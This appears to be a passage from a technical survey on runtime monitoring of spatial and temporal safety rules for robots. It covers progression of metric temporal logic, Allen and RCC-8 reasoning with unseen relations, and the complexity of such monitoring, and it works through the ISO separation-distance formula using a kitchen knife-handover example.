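Progression avoids storing the trace by rewriting the formula after each observation into what must hold from then on. de Leng and Heintz (2019), in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty*, give the procedure for MTL. It assumes that the truth of every proposition is known at every step. For the operators used here, the rewriting works like this:

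- A proposition becomes true or false, according to the observation.
- "Always p" becomes the rewritten p together with "always p".
- "Within k steps q" becomes true if q holds now. Otherwise it becomes "within k − 1 steps q", counted from the next step, or false if k was already 0.

In the rule "always (if G overlaps Z, then within 5 steps G DC Z)", "overlaps" means that the interiors of G and Z share some space, which is the set {PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPi, NTPPi, EQ}. Contact alone, EC, is neither an overlap nor DC. The table follows one intrusion. The rule itself also remains in force after every step.

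| Step | Relation of G to Z | When G must be DC Z | After simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EC | no requirement | no requirement |
| 2 | PO | at some step from 3 to 7 | from 3 to 7 |
| 3 | PO | from 4 to 7, and from 4 to 8 | from 4 to 7 |
| 4 | PO | from 5 to 7, and from 5 to 9 | from 5 to 7 |
| 5 | EC | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 6 | EC | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | DC | no requirement | no requirement |

Each step of overlap creates a new requirement, but a simplification rule removes it because its deadline is later than the existing one. At step 5 the knife retreats to the edge of the zone, but this does not meet the requirement, because the safety rule requires DC (disconnected). If the knife were still touching the zone at step 7, the formula would become false and the verdict would be "violated".

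de Leng and Heintz draw all the formulas that can arise from a rule of this shape as a graph, with observations as the arrows between them. There are six formulas plus "false". A deadline of two seconds at 30 observations a second would give 61 formulas plus "false", which is still tiny.

Other rules can produce many more formulas. If the knife must be DC exactly 5 steps after every overlap, no requirement makes another redundant. The monitor must record which of the last five steps had an overlap, so 2⁵ = 32 formulas are possible, and a delay of 60 steps allows 2⁶⁰. The monitor holds only one of these at a time, with at most 60 requirements in it, so it can still run if the whole graph isn't built in advance. Nested operators can make even one formula large. Rewriting "p until q" leaves a copy of the whole formula beside the rewritten p and q, and when p and q contain temporal operators,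 the next step copies those too. de Leng and Heintz note that the formula may grow exponentially.

A time bound limits this growth because every requirement becomes true or false by the time its window closes. But a wide window keeps requirements unresolved for longer, and de Leng and Heintz warn that graphs for formulas with large time intervals tend to become very large. The growth depends on the number of time steps in the window, so a two-second window takes less work to check at 10 observations a second than at 100.

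Progression alone does not guarantee the earliest verdict. After the stop button is pressed in the handover example, the rewritten formula requires the hand to stay inside the zone, the knife to stay clear of the zone, and the touch still to happen. No simplification rule reduces this to "false", so after every observation the monitor has to pass the formula to a satisfiability procedure that includes the composition table.

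### Allen relations as temporal logic

Roşu and Bensalem connect Allen's algebra to LTL by replacing each interval with a proposition that is true at the time points inside it. Let "cutting" and "reaching" be two such propositions. To behave like an interval, "cutting" must hold at some point and must not return after a gap:

eventually cutting, and not eventually (cutting and eventually (not cutting and eventually cutting))

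Each relation then becomes a short formula. "The cut is before the reach" translates to

eventually (cutting and eventually (neither and eventually reaching))

where "neither" means that the robot is not cutting and the person is not reaching. "Meets" requires that no such idle moment separates the two. The translation is linear in the size of the specification and uses only "always" and "eventually". Satisfiability for that fragment of LTL is NP-complete, so it is NP-complete for the Allen specifications too.

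Ordinary LTL tools performed poorly on the translated formulas. Roşu and Bensalem tested them on a toy planning problem in which a monkey climbs a tree to fetch a banana. The monitor generated for a subformula with four interval relations, about a quarter of the translated specification, had more than 60,000 edges. The generator ran out of memory on the full formula.

Roşu and Bensalem's algorithm gives each interval relation a small state machine. The machine for "the cut meets the reach" stays in its starting state until one of the two begins. If the reach begins first, or both begin together, the relation is false. If the cut begins first, the machine stays in a second state until the cut ends, and the relation is true only if the reach starts at that step. The specification becomes a Boolean formula with one variable per relation, and the monitor fills in each variable once its machine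 has determined whether the relation is true. After each event, a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver checks whether the formula can still be made true. Roşu and Bensalem conclude that monitoring is NP-complete for Allen specifications, whereas it is EXPSPACE-complete for LTL in general.

This approach also makes mutual exclusion between cutting and reaching easier to deal with, even though it lies outside the tractable ORD-Horn subset, as the previous section showed. Here the constraint is a disjunction of four variables, for "before", "after", "meets" and "met by". Two intervals need only a few state machines, and SAT solvers are designed to handle disjunctions.

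The algorithm does not always detect a violation as early as Roşu and Bensalem state, though. For example, a specification might require both "the cut is before the reach" and "the reach is before the cut". The solver treats the two relations as separate Boolean variables, so it does not detect the contradiction until one of the intervals begins. This is a counterexample to the correctness proof, which assumes that an observed run rules out a conjunction only if it rules out one of the conjuncts. An engineer could add the missing reasoning about Allen's relations by running algebraic closure on the specification beforehand, or by adding the composition table to the Boolean formula as extra clauses. The NP bound should still hold, since a monitor can store the order of the endpoints it has seen and check whether the remaining ones can still be arranged to satisfy the specification.

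Roşu and Bensalem tested the algorithm offline on traces from Gromit, an exploration rover at NASA Ames. They had no access to the rover's execution platform, but the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse gave them 100 traces generated by the platform and a specification with more than 100 interval relations. Checking the traces took negligible time. They expected the traces to be correct, which they were, so they ran the SAT solver only once per trace, at the end. The result suggests that checking recorded traces is fast for a classical robot with a planner. The test did not cover reaching a verdict before a trace ends, and no neural network controlled the rover.

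They also warn that sampling can make the monitor record the wrong relation. If the cut ends 60 milliseconds before the reach begins, a camera that takes ten frames a second may capture no frame in the gap, and the monitor then records "meets" instead of "before". It would wrongly pass a rule that requires "meets" and wrongly fail one that requires "before". A mutual exclusion rule allows both relations, so this error does not affect it, but sampling can also hide a real violation of that rule, which is worse. If the reach begins 60 milliseconds before the cut ends and no frame captures the overlap, the monitor again records "meets" and misses the violation. Lowering the observation rate shortens progression formulas but makes such misses more likely.

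### Interval rules over event streams

Some tools compute intervals from a stream of events and then look for Allen-style patterns among them. One is nfer, a rule language developed with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A rule such as "danger ← cut overlap reach" creates an interval labelled "danger" wherever a cut and a reach share more than an instant of time. (nfer's "overlap" is broader than Allen's.) Its users have found false alarms among the Curiosity rover's warnings and unstable gear shifts in an autonomous vehicle's logs.

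The evaluation problem for nfer is a trace-checking problem: deciding whether given rules produce a given interval from a given trace. Kauffman and Zimmermann (2023) proved in *The complexity of evaluating nfer* that it is undecidable for the full language, because intervals can carry numbers and rules can take their own output as input, which is enough to simulate a two-counter machine. Restricting the language makes the problem easier. The table gives the 2023 results for rules that only test for the presence of intervals, and the data-free case, which Kauffman, Larsen and Zimmermann (2024) settled in *The Complexity of Data-Free Nfer*.

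| Data on the intervals | Rules may feed on their own output | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| unbounded numbers | yes | undecidable |
| unbounded numbers | no | NEXPTIME-complete |
| finitely many values | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| finitely many values | no | PSPACE-complete |
| none | yes | polynomial time |

EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case, and NEXPTIME-complete ones are at least as hard. Kauffman and Zimmermann also found a polynomial-time algorithm for finitely many data values when nfer keeps only minimal intervals, which they describe as the most common way to use it.

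Evaluation takes polynomial time in data-free nfer, but Kauffman and colleagues proved that satisfiability, the question of whether any trace would produce the target interval, is undecidable. Their proof combines recursive rules, which can use their own output as input, with rules that test for the absence of an interval. Without absence tests, satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, and without recursive rules it is still decidable. So no monitor for the data-free language can always tell whether a "danger" interval is still possible, although finding those that have already occurred is easy.

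RTEC, a program for recognising composite events in data streams, can do the easy task quickly. *Complex Event Recognition with Allen Relations* (Mantenoglou, Kelesis and Artikis) extends it with Allen's relations. For each condition, such as "vessel A is near vessel B", the program keeps a sorted list of the longest intervals during which the condition holds. To find all pairs of intervals that stand in a given relation, it moves one pointer along each list and advances a pointer once the current interval cannot match anything further on. This takes one pass, so the running time is linear in the number of intervals.

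When processing a stream, the program reasons over a sliding window and discards older events. It caches intervals that ended before the window if they might still stand in the relation being checked to a future interval. A finished interval is before every future interval, so correct answers for "before" would require keeping every interval forever. Mantenoglou and colleagues therefore limit how far back the program keeps intervals and ignore those that ended earlier.

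The program was tested on 18 million position signals from 5,000 vessels near Brest. One pattern flagged a suspicious rendezvous when a vessel stopped transmitting while it was close to another. The program computed all Allen relations among 20,000 intervals in 0.15 seconds. Two earlier systems, AEGLE and D2IA, took 71.5 and 395 seconds. With fifteen maritime patterns and one-day windows of about 19,000 intervals each, the program needed 40 milliseconds per window and D2IA needed 410.

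A robot arm would generate far fewer intervals in a window of a few seconds, so the program should be fast enough. A greater concern is that it may revise its answers. If readings arrive late, it can first compute a reach that ends too soon and then lengthen it at the next query, which may change "the reach is during the cut" to "the cut overlaps the reach". Such revisions are acceptable in a coastguard's log, but a robot can't undo an emergency stop triggered by the first answer.

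Roşu and Bensalem's specifications name each interval individually, and each named interval must occur exactly once, so a kitchen robot that makes hundreds of cuts would need a separate name for each one. In *Monitoring First-Order Interval Logic*, Havelund, Omer and Peled (2021) extend Allen's logic so that a rule can cover all intervals of a kind and the data they carry, for example "no cut by any arm shares time with a reach by any person". They built a monitor for this logic and also translated it into a first-order past-time temporal logic, the input logic of the existing tool DejaVu. Past-time formulas concern only events that have already happened, so DejaVu can check them against the trace as the run proceeds.

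### Constraints over numbers and data

Many safety rules mix relations with measured quantities. Felli and colleagues study formulas whose atoms are linear constraints on numbers and may compare a variable with its value at the next step. Early-verdict monitoring is undecidable for this language in general, because formulas can encode a counter with constraints such as "the next x equals x + 1". Felli and colleagues also identify classes of formulas for which a monitor always exists.

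| Constraints allowed | Example | Early verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| any linear constraint within one step | distance + margin > 100 | always computable |
| order comparisons, also across steps | next distance ≥ distance | always computable |
| comparisons across steps that form only short chains | eventually (next x > 2y) | always computable |
| minimum differences across steps, over whole numbers | next x − x ≥ 5 | no general procedure |

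One of their examples shows why comparisons across steps are harder. The rule is that x never decreases and at some point equals 2. After the values 0 and 1 the rule can still be satisfied, but after 0, 1 and 3 it cannot. The automaton for the formula is in the same state in both cases, so the monitor must also work out which values of x still allow the rule to be satisfied from that state, here x ≤ 2.

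The last row of the table is surprising because satisfiability is decidable for those constraints. But to rule out "violated", a monitor must check whether the formula can still hold, and to rule out "satisfied", it must check whether the formula's negation can hold. The negation of "differs by at least 5" is "differs by less than 5", which falls outside that class of constraints and makes the problem undecidable. A limit on how far an arm may move in one step has this "less than" form. An engineer can avoid the undecidability by treating speed as a separate measured quantity with its own threshold, but the monitor then no longer accounts for the connection between speed and position.

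*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) extends early verdicts to structured data, such as entries in a database. In its example, a software agent must always bookmark the cheapest concert ticket seen so far, and a rule requires it to finally settle on ticket 123, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a cheaper ticket, the rule can no longer be satisfied. A monitor that examines only the past would report this when the run ends, while the paper's monitor reports it immediately. It works backwards from the accepting states of an automaton to compute, for every state, the condition the current data must meet for the rule to remain satisfiable. It can store these conditions and reuse them for later traces.

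The procedure always terminates if the references between kinds of data contain no cycles and the only arithmetic is order comparison. Gianola and colleagues also prove that it terminates when only finitely many different expressions about the data exist, or when the rules look back over a bounded number of steps. They implemented the method in a prototype called MONTHE.

### What this implies for RCC-8

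None of these works proves a decidability result for monitoring RCC-8 atoms, so the conclusions here are inferences. The most general one needs only the satisfiability results of the previous section. A monitor can encode its observations as a formula ("G DC Z, and next G EC Z, and so on") and conjoin it with the specification. If the conjunction is unsatisfiable, the verdict is "violated". If the observations are unsatisfiable together with the negated specification, the verdict is "satisfied". Early verdicts are therefore computable in polynomial space for ST0 and ST1, and with higher complexity for ST1⁺. Minimum differences cause no problem here, because the negation of an RCC-8 relation is the set of the other seven.

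When rules compare regions only within a single step, as in ST0, an engineer can do the spatial reasoning before the robot starts. Three regions have 8³ = 512 combinations of base relations, and the composition table allows 193 of them. In the kitchen the hand is always inside the zone, which leaves 23 combinations for the knife. An automaton restricted to those 23 gives the earliest verdict by table lookup, so NP-completeness has no practical effect. Five regions have about a billion combinations before the composition table rules any out. A monitor for a crowded workspace would therefore have to solve consistency problems while the robot moves, and these would be easier if the rules stayed within a tractable subset.

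The "earliest" verdict here depends on what is logically possible for regions, so it can come much later than one based on what an arm can physically do. Suppose the knife is deep in the zone and must be clear of it by the next step. RCC-8 permits a change from PO to DC between two observations, even with continuity constraints, because the knife may pass through EC in between. The verdict therefore stays "not yet known" until the deadline has passed, although no arm could withdraw that fast. An earlier warning requires a model of how quickly the arm can move, which neither RCC-8 nor Allen's algebra contains.

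## How does a monitor reach a verdict when some spatial relations are unseen?

When the perception system outputs the relation between the knife and the hand, the monitor can check "always (G DC H)" with one comparison per step. If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the hand, that relation is missing, and a geometric check can't measure the distance without the hand's position. A monitor with a constraint network can still narrow down the possible relations, sometimes to just one.

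### The hidden hand

The inference needs two facts: the hand is inside the protective zone (H NTPP Z), and the knife stands in some observed relation to that zone. The zone therefore has to come from something other than a view of the hand. For example, a body tracker could follow the person's shoulder and elbow and draw Z around everything the hand can reach. Composing the knife's relation to Z with Z NTPPi H then gives these results:

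| Knife to zone | Possible relations of knife to hand | "G DC H" |
|---|---|---|
| DC | DC | true |
| EC | DC | true |
| PO | DC, EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi | unknown |
| TPP | DC, EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi | unknown |
| NTPP | all eight | unknown |
| TPPi, NTPPi or EQ | NTPPi | false |

The monitor reaches a definite verdict when the knife is clear of the zone or only touches its edge. When the knife is partly inside the zone, five relations remain possible, so the verdict is unknown. When the knife is fully inside the zone and clear of its edge, composition rules out none of the relations.

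If the robot stops whenever the verdict is unknown, then while the hand is hidden, the rule "never touch the hand" in effect becomes the stricter rule "never enter the zone".

An engineer could program this one inference by hand, but a constraint network is more useful when several partial facts combine in a way nobody planned for. Suppose a pressure mat detects that the hand is resting on the left half of the counter, and let L be the space above that half. The camera shows that the blade overlaps Z but is clear of L. From G DC L and H {TPP, NTPP} L, composition gives G DC H. Intersecting this with the five earlier possibilities leaves only DC, so the verdict is again "true", although no sensor has directly observed the relation between the blade and the hand.

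### Spatial rules on unmanned aircraft

A group at Linköping University built a monitor of this kind for unmanned aircraft. It runs on DyKnow, the group's software for turning sensor data into streams of time-stamped values. *Semantically Grounded Stream Reasoning Integrated with ROS* (Heintz) connected DyKnow to the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which programs exchange messages. *Spatio-Temporal Stream Reasoning with Incomplete Spatial Information* (Heintz and de Leng, 2014) added RCC-8.

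At each time point, their system collects the known relations and passes them to GQR, a general solver for qualitative calculi, which computes the algebraic closure. This gives a set of possible base relations for each pair of regions. An evaluator then progresses the MTL formula over these sets, using three truth values. "G DC H" is true if DC is the only relation in the set, false if DC is not in the set, and unknown otherwise. An "or" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and unknown otherwise. An "and" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise.

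This "unknown" differs from the verdict "not yet known", which concerns the future and may change as the robot keeps running. An unknown relation concerns a past moment, and the monitor will get no better observation of it. If the hand was hidden during an intrusion, the monitor may never determine whether the blade touched it.

The main example is a rule that an aircraft may not stay over an urban area for more than three minutes. With U for the area that the aircraft occupies, it reads, for every urban region r:

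always (if U PO r, then within 180 seconds U DC r)

A variant gives the aircraft 60 seconds to leave or to climb above 100 metres, which combines a spatial relation with a measured altitude. Both formulas start the clock on PO, which holds only while the aircraft's area straddles the city boundary. An aircraft that takes off in the middle of the city and lands there again is in the relation NTPP to the city throughout, so the clock never starts. Replacing PO with the set of all overlapping relations would fix this.

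Heintz and de Leng also work through a case in which no sensor reports the relation used in the rule. The case can be read as three districts, a, c and d, that all touch each other, and a moving region b, such as the ground in view of the aircraft's camera. The rule is "always (if a PO b, then eventually a DC b)".

| Step | Observed | Inferred relation of a to b | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
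| 1 | c NTPP b | PO, TPP or NTPP | a PO b is unknown |
| 2 | d TPPi b | DC or EC | a DC b is unknown |
| 3 | d NTPPi b | DC | a DC b is true |

At step 1 the monitor can't determine whether the rule has started to require anything. At step 3 district a is certainly out of view, so any requirement from step 1 has been met. The monitor therefore clears the requirement, even though it is still unknown whether there was one.

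All of this depends on the system treating missing information as unknown. When DyKnow synchronises several streams and one has no value for the current moment, it normally uses the latest earlier value, on the assumption that the stream contains every change. The spatial database likewise keeps the last reported relation until a new report replaces it. If the knife was clear of the hand in the last camera observation, the monitor will keep treating G DC H as true after the hand disappears from view. An engineer has to make the system report the loss of sight and replace the old relation with the set of all eight relations. Heintz's stream specifications help here because they can set a maximum delay, such as 100 milliseconds, and trigger a warning when a stream exceeds it.

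### Speed, and what the monitor was watching

The algebraic closure may have to be recomputed at every time step, so Heintz and de Leng's system reuses part of it. The system computes the closure once for regions that do not move relative to each other, such as buildings and districts, then adds the constraints on moving regions at each step. It counts a region as fixed when its relations have not changed for a chosen number of milliseconds, and a wrong guess only adds computing time.

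The tests used random networks of 20 to 500 regions, a quarter of them moving, in which each constraint allowed four base relations on average. Near the phase transition, at about nine constraints per region, reuse cut computation time by about 35%. The saving approached 100% for small networks. For large networks with few constraints, reuse was slower than starting over. The comparison excludes the time initially spent processing the fixed regions.

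Evaluating the temporal part of a rule is fast. The aircraft's onboard computer took about 60 milliseconds to progress 1,000 instances of a formula with three nested temporal operators. At that rate, a kitchen robot with a dozen rules would need less than a millisecond per frame.

Heintz and de Leng chose closure over a complete search to save time. As in the ring of five regions, closure can keep relations that no arrangement allows. This fault is tolerable in a monitor because an extra relation can only change a verdict of "true" or "false" to "unknown", not to its opposite.

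The evidence comes from classical autonomy software, not neural policies. On the aircraft, a planner generated each plan together with the formulas for monitoring it. De Leng (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Stream Reasoning with Adaptive State Stream Generation*, put a later version of DyKnow on NAO humanoid robots, but that case study was about switching to another data source when one fails. The spatial timings come from random networks, not flights. The monitor doesn't depend on the controller's internals, so the same procedure should work with a learned controller. These experiments don't show how often a learned robot's perception would supply enough relations for a definite verdict.

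### Rules whose parts are all unknown

Heintz and de Leng admit a flaw in their evaluator. If closure leaves only DC and PO as possible relations between a and b, the rule "a DC b or a PO b" must be true. The evaluator still returns unknown, because it evaluates the two parts separately, each is unknown, and it treats "unknown or unknown" as unknown.

This would happen in the kitchen too if an engineer drew the zone so tightly that the hand touched its boundary from inside (H TPP Z), and the knife touched the zone from outside (G EC Z). Composition would then leave DC and EC as the possible relations between knife and hand. If a rule let the knife touch the hand but not overlap it, written as "G DC H or G EC H", the monitor would return unknown even though it had enough information to pass the rule.

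For a single pair of regions, the evaluator can easily repair this by treating {DC, EC} as one atom and comparing it with the set of possible relations. The atom is true if every possible relation is in {DC, EC}, false if none is, and unknown otherwise.

The repair does not help when a rule involves two pairs of objects. Suppose the tool tray and the work area do not overlap, and nothing reports where the knife is. The knife can't be inside both, so "the knife is not inside the tray, or it is not inside the work area" holds in every possible arrangement. But the evaluator evaluates each half as unknown, and therefore the whole as unknown too. To get the right answer, it would have to check complete arrangements instead of one relation at a time.

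### Tracking every possible run

In *Partial-State Progression for Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic*, de Leng and Heintz (2018) represent an incomplete observation as the set of all complete states that fit it, and progress the formula through each one. Their 2019 version attaches probabilities to those states.

The method assigns a probability to each formula in the graph of rewritten formulas. At the start, the original rule has probability 1. After each observation, the program divides each formula's probability among the formulas that the possible states lead to. Different histories that produce the same formula merge, so the program does not have to list every history. The probability assigned to "false" is the probability that the run has already broken the rule, whatever happens next.

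De Leng (2019), in *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Incomplete State Information*, gives the example of an autonomous ship with a landing deck. Whenever the ship becomes unstable, a stable period of three minutes must begin within five minutes. The stability sensor then stops giving clear readings, so the program assumes a 90% probability that the ship is stable at each step. After ten minutes, the program calculates a probability of at least 21% that the ship has violated the rule, whereas a three-valued monitor could only have reported "unknown".

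The graph can become large, so the program has two ways to shrink it. It can delete formulas that have received no probability for a set number of steps, which does not reduce accuracy because the program can generate them again. It can also cap the number of formulas and delete the least probable ones, along with their probability. De Leng and Heintz call this lost probability "leaked" and prove that it bounds the error. If 20% has reached "false" and 1% has leaked, the true probability of a violation is between 20% and 21%.

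They measured the overhead on a rule with one proposition, p: whenever p is false, a period of 10 time units in which p stays true must begin within the next 100 time units. The data stream reported p as true in 80% of steps and gave no value in the rest.

| Setting | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| nothing deleted | 226,867 | 144 seconds |
| formulas without probability deleted after one step | 226,867 | 91 seconds |
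| the same, with at most 175 formulas kept | 222,599 | 89 seconds |

Almost all the saving came from the deletions that did not reduce accuracy. The fastest setting handled just under 2,500 states per second, far more than a camera produces, but it ran on a six-core workstation processor with 50 gigabytes of memory available.

The 2018 paper suggests using the method for the spatial monitor, but neither paper tests it on that monitor. The program tries every combination of truth values, which takes little computation for one proposition. Three regions have 24 propositions of the form "this pair stands in this base relation", which give about 17 million combinations. Only 23 of these combinations are possible when the hand is inside the zone, so an engineer would have to list the consistent arrangements in advance and give the program only those.

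A more serious difficulty is that the experiments treat all complete states as equally likely. If the hand is hidden and the knife overlaps the zone, each of the five possible relations between knife and hand would have a probability of 20%, giving an 80% chance that the knife is touching or cutting the hand. That 80% depends on how RCC-8 divides up the possibilities, not on how often knives touch hands. De Leng and Heintz take the distribution as given and leave learning it from data to future work.

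The method also assumes that each step is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of moving objects. Suppose the knife has just entered the zone and must be clear of it within five steps, but the camera loses sight of it for all five. If the knife has an independent 80% chance of being clear at each step, the chance of a violation is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a knife that is in the zone at one step will probably still be there at the next. In the extreme case where it either leaves at once or stays throughout, the chance of a violation is 20%, more than 600 times as high.

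Over a long run, a monitor can make the opposite error and overstate the chance of a violation. In the timing experiment, the stream never reported p as false, yet the run ended because 99% of the probability had reached a verdict, which for an "always" rule can only be "violated". Any small chance of failure at each unseen moment adds up to near certainty if the robot runs for long enough. A monitor would do better to report the probability for each intrusion separately.

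### Relations between regions at different times

Some rules compare regions at two different moments. The ST1 rule "always (G {DC, EC} next H)" forbids the knife from overlapping the space the hand is about to fill. No single camera frame can show that relation, because the knife's current position and the hand's next position occur at different times.

*Qualitative Spatio-Temporal Stream Reasoning With Unobservable Intertemporal Spatial Relations Using Landmarks* (De Leng and Heintz, 2016) introduced Metric Spatio-Temporal Logic (MSTL) for such rules. MSTL combines MTL with RCC-8 and allows "next" to apply to a region. A monitor can't look ahead, so it waits one step and rewrites the condition to compare the knife's previous region with the hand's current one.

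When the relation between two regions is unseen, the monitor still has to work it out. If it combines the relations from two frames into one network, with a separate copy of each region for each frame, no constraint links the two frames. Any of the eight relations could then hold between a region in one frame and a region in the other. For example, if two regions overlap in the first frame and are disconnected in the second, either or both may have moved.

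De Leng and Heintz connect the halves with landmarks, which are regions assumed not to change between frames. In the kitchen, the work area W could be a landmark. Suppose the knife is inside W in the first frame, and the hand is clear of W in the second. Because W has not changed, composition gives NTPP ∘ DC = {DC}, so the knife's position in the first frame does not overlap the hand's position in the second. If the hand partly overlaps W in the second frame, five relations between those two positions are possible, so the verdict is unknown.

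The 2016 experiments measured how much landmarks help in random networks of 20 to 200 regions, with 5,700 pairs of frames for each setting. Without landmarks, all the relations across time between moving regions were completely unknown. With one landmark for every ten other regions, about 80% were completely unknown, and with nine for every ten, 30% were. Even the relations that landmarks narrowed had four or five possibilities on average, so most verdicts would have been "unknown". The relations between moving regions and landmarks were vague in these networks, so a robot that can see exactly how each object relates to its work surfaces would probably do better.

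A moving landmark is dangerous because the monitor may not detect the movement. De Leng and Heintz show that a single landmark can never cause a contradiction, so if W is the space above a chopping board and someone slides the board between frames, the network stays consistent. The monitor can then report that the hand avoided the knife's old position when the hand actually moved into it. Two landmarks can expose the error if the relation between them changes, but de Leng and Heintz assume that the landmarks are well chosen and attribute any contradiction to faulty observations.

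If a robot has calibrated coordinates, it is easier to store the knife's shape from the last frame and compare it directly with the hand's shape in this one. The coordinate system relates the two shapes, so the robot doesn't need landmarks. Landmarks are useful mainly when the relations come without coordinates, for example from a person's description.

De Leng's thesis identifies another open problem with "next". The word refers to the next state in the stream, so its meaning depends on the frame rate. The rule above keeps the knife out of the space where the hand will be a tenth of a second later if the robot takes 10 frames a second, but only a hundredth of a second later if it takes 100.

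## Which safety constraints can the calculi not express?

The relations of a qualitative calculus compare objects with one another, not with fixed units of length, time or weight. Dylla and colleagues explain that space and time have no universally important values, so the concepts that carry over between settings are usually relative. Safety engineering does have important values, such as the distance a robot arm needs to stop. The calculi cannot express a rule that contains such a value unless an engineer first represents the value as an object, for example by drawing a zone of that size.

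### Rules sorted by what they need

Two more calculi cover direction and motion. The cardinal direction calculus has nine relations between points in the plane, such as "north of" and "north-east of". Its frame of reference is fixed, so in a kitchen "north" could mean towards the far side of the counter. The Qualitative Trajectory Calculus (QTC) describes two moving points. In its simplest form, each point is moving towards the other, moving away from it or doing neither, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 base relations. Larger variants, with up to 305 relations, also record which point is faster and which side each one moves to.

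| Need | Example rule | RCC-8 | Allen | Cardinal directions | QTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| topology | the knife stays out of the hand's zone | yes | no | no | no |
| order in time | the cut ends before the reach begins | no | yes | no | no |
| direction | the knife stays north of the hand | no | no | yes | no |
| relative motion | the knife does not approach the hand | no | no | no | yes |
| distance | the arm stays 1.2 m from the person | with a ready-made zone | no | no | no |
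| speed | the arm moves at 0.25 m/s or less | no | no | no | with a reference point |
| force | the gripper presses on the hand with at most 100 N | no | no | no | no |
| probability | the chance of contact is below one in a million | no | no | no | no |
| counting | at most two people are in the work area | no | no | no | no |

The cardinal direction calculus cannot express the convention of passing knives handle first, because it treats the knife as a point and has no relation for which way the blade faces. Calculi of oriented points have such relations, but according to Dylla and colleagues, checking consistency in them is NP-hard even for base relations, while cardinal directions need only cubic time. A monitor that observes the blade's direction directly avoids this computation.

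In the kitchen, QTC supplies the useful rule that the knife must not move towards the hand while the knife overlaps the zone. But the relation is the same whether the knife is ten centimetres or ten metres from the hand. QTC also treats the knife as a point, although the tip of a blade can swing towards a hand while the middle moves away. Dylla and colleagues list no complexity result for QTC in their overview.

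In the variants of QTC that compare speeds, an engineer can express a speed limit by adding an imaginary point that always moves at 0.25 m/s and requiring the arm never to move faster than it. INDU adds a comparison of durations to Allen's interval relations. Seven of Allen's thirteen relations already determine which interval is longer, and the other six each split into three, so INDU has 7 + 6 × 3 = 25 base relations. It can similarly express a deadline by using an imaginary two-second interval as a reference. In both cases, the engineer supplies the number from outside the calculus.

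Constraints that count objects require Boolean logic in addition to the calculi's relations. To allow at most two of ten known people into the work area, an engineer can state, for each of the 120 possible groups of three, that at least one member is outside. A constraint network can't express this rule because it allows alternatives only among the relations for a single pair of objects. The rule also doesn't cover an eleventh person who walks in.

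No similar workaround lets the calculi express limits on force. EC holds both when a hand rests against the gripper and when the gripper strikes the hand. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the usual industrial rule, which permits contact as long as the energy transferred to the person stays below a threshold. The threshold depends on the body part's stiffness and the force it can tolerate. Together with the masses of the arm and the body part, this threshold determines a speed limit.

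### How far must an arm stay from a person?

In speed and separation monitoring, an industrial arm slows down or stops as a person comes near. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published the method's distance formula in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of that specification. The formulas are now in its Annex L, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes, and anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with that annex.

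The required distance is a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains the terms. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so braking takes 0.4 seconds. The calculation uses the ISO/TS 15066 method's constant of 1.6 m/s for the person's speed.

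| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | how far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| S_r | how far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | how far the arm moves while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.08 |
| Z_d + Z_r | position errors for the person and the arm | 0.02 + 0.02, assumed | 0.04 |
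| S_p | required distance | | 1.22 |

The last three assumed values come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which applied the formula to a small UR5 arm. It set the person's speed at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. Using that speed here would reduce the result by 40 cm, so the assumed speed of the person affects the result more than anything the arm does.

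Reaction time matters too, particularly when a neural network detects the person. In the example, every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm, because both the person and the arm keep moving. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require worst-case rather than typical execution times. The same framework leaves out S_s on the ground that it is meant to keep the robot from stopping at all. In the example, that would remove 20 cm that a braking arm does travel.

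Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying S_h by 1 for a person and by 0 for a machine such as a delivery trolley. A thermal camera can tell the two apart. The required distance from a trolley would then be only 0.42 m. They also suggest multiplying S_h by the probability that the object is a person. At 50%, the required distance would be 0.82 m, which is 40 cm too short if the object is a person. Averaging the two distances in this way does not limit the probability of harm. A rule that limited it would keep the full 1.22 m until the probability of a person was very small.

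No composition of RCC-8 relations produces the number 1.22. An engineer has to calculate it, draw a zone Z that contains every point within 1.22 m of the person, and then write

always (R {DC, EC} Z)

where R is the space that the arm and its knife fill. The rule allows EC because the standard requires a distance of at least S_p, and at exactly that distance the arm touches the edge of the zone.

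### What happens when the radius depends on speed?

With the same assumptions, the required distance at an arm speed of v metres per second is

S_p(v) = 0.28 + 0.74v + 0.2v²

This gives 0.70 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.48 m at 0.25 m/s. In practice the person's speed and both directions of movement also vary, so the distance "changes all the time", as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts it.

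The simplest repair is to fix the radius at the value required at the highest speed, 1.22 m. An arm that has slowed to half speed needs a radius of only 0.70 m, but it would still have to keep to the larger one. Around a person standing at one point, it would have to stay out of 4.7 square metres of floor instead of 1.5.

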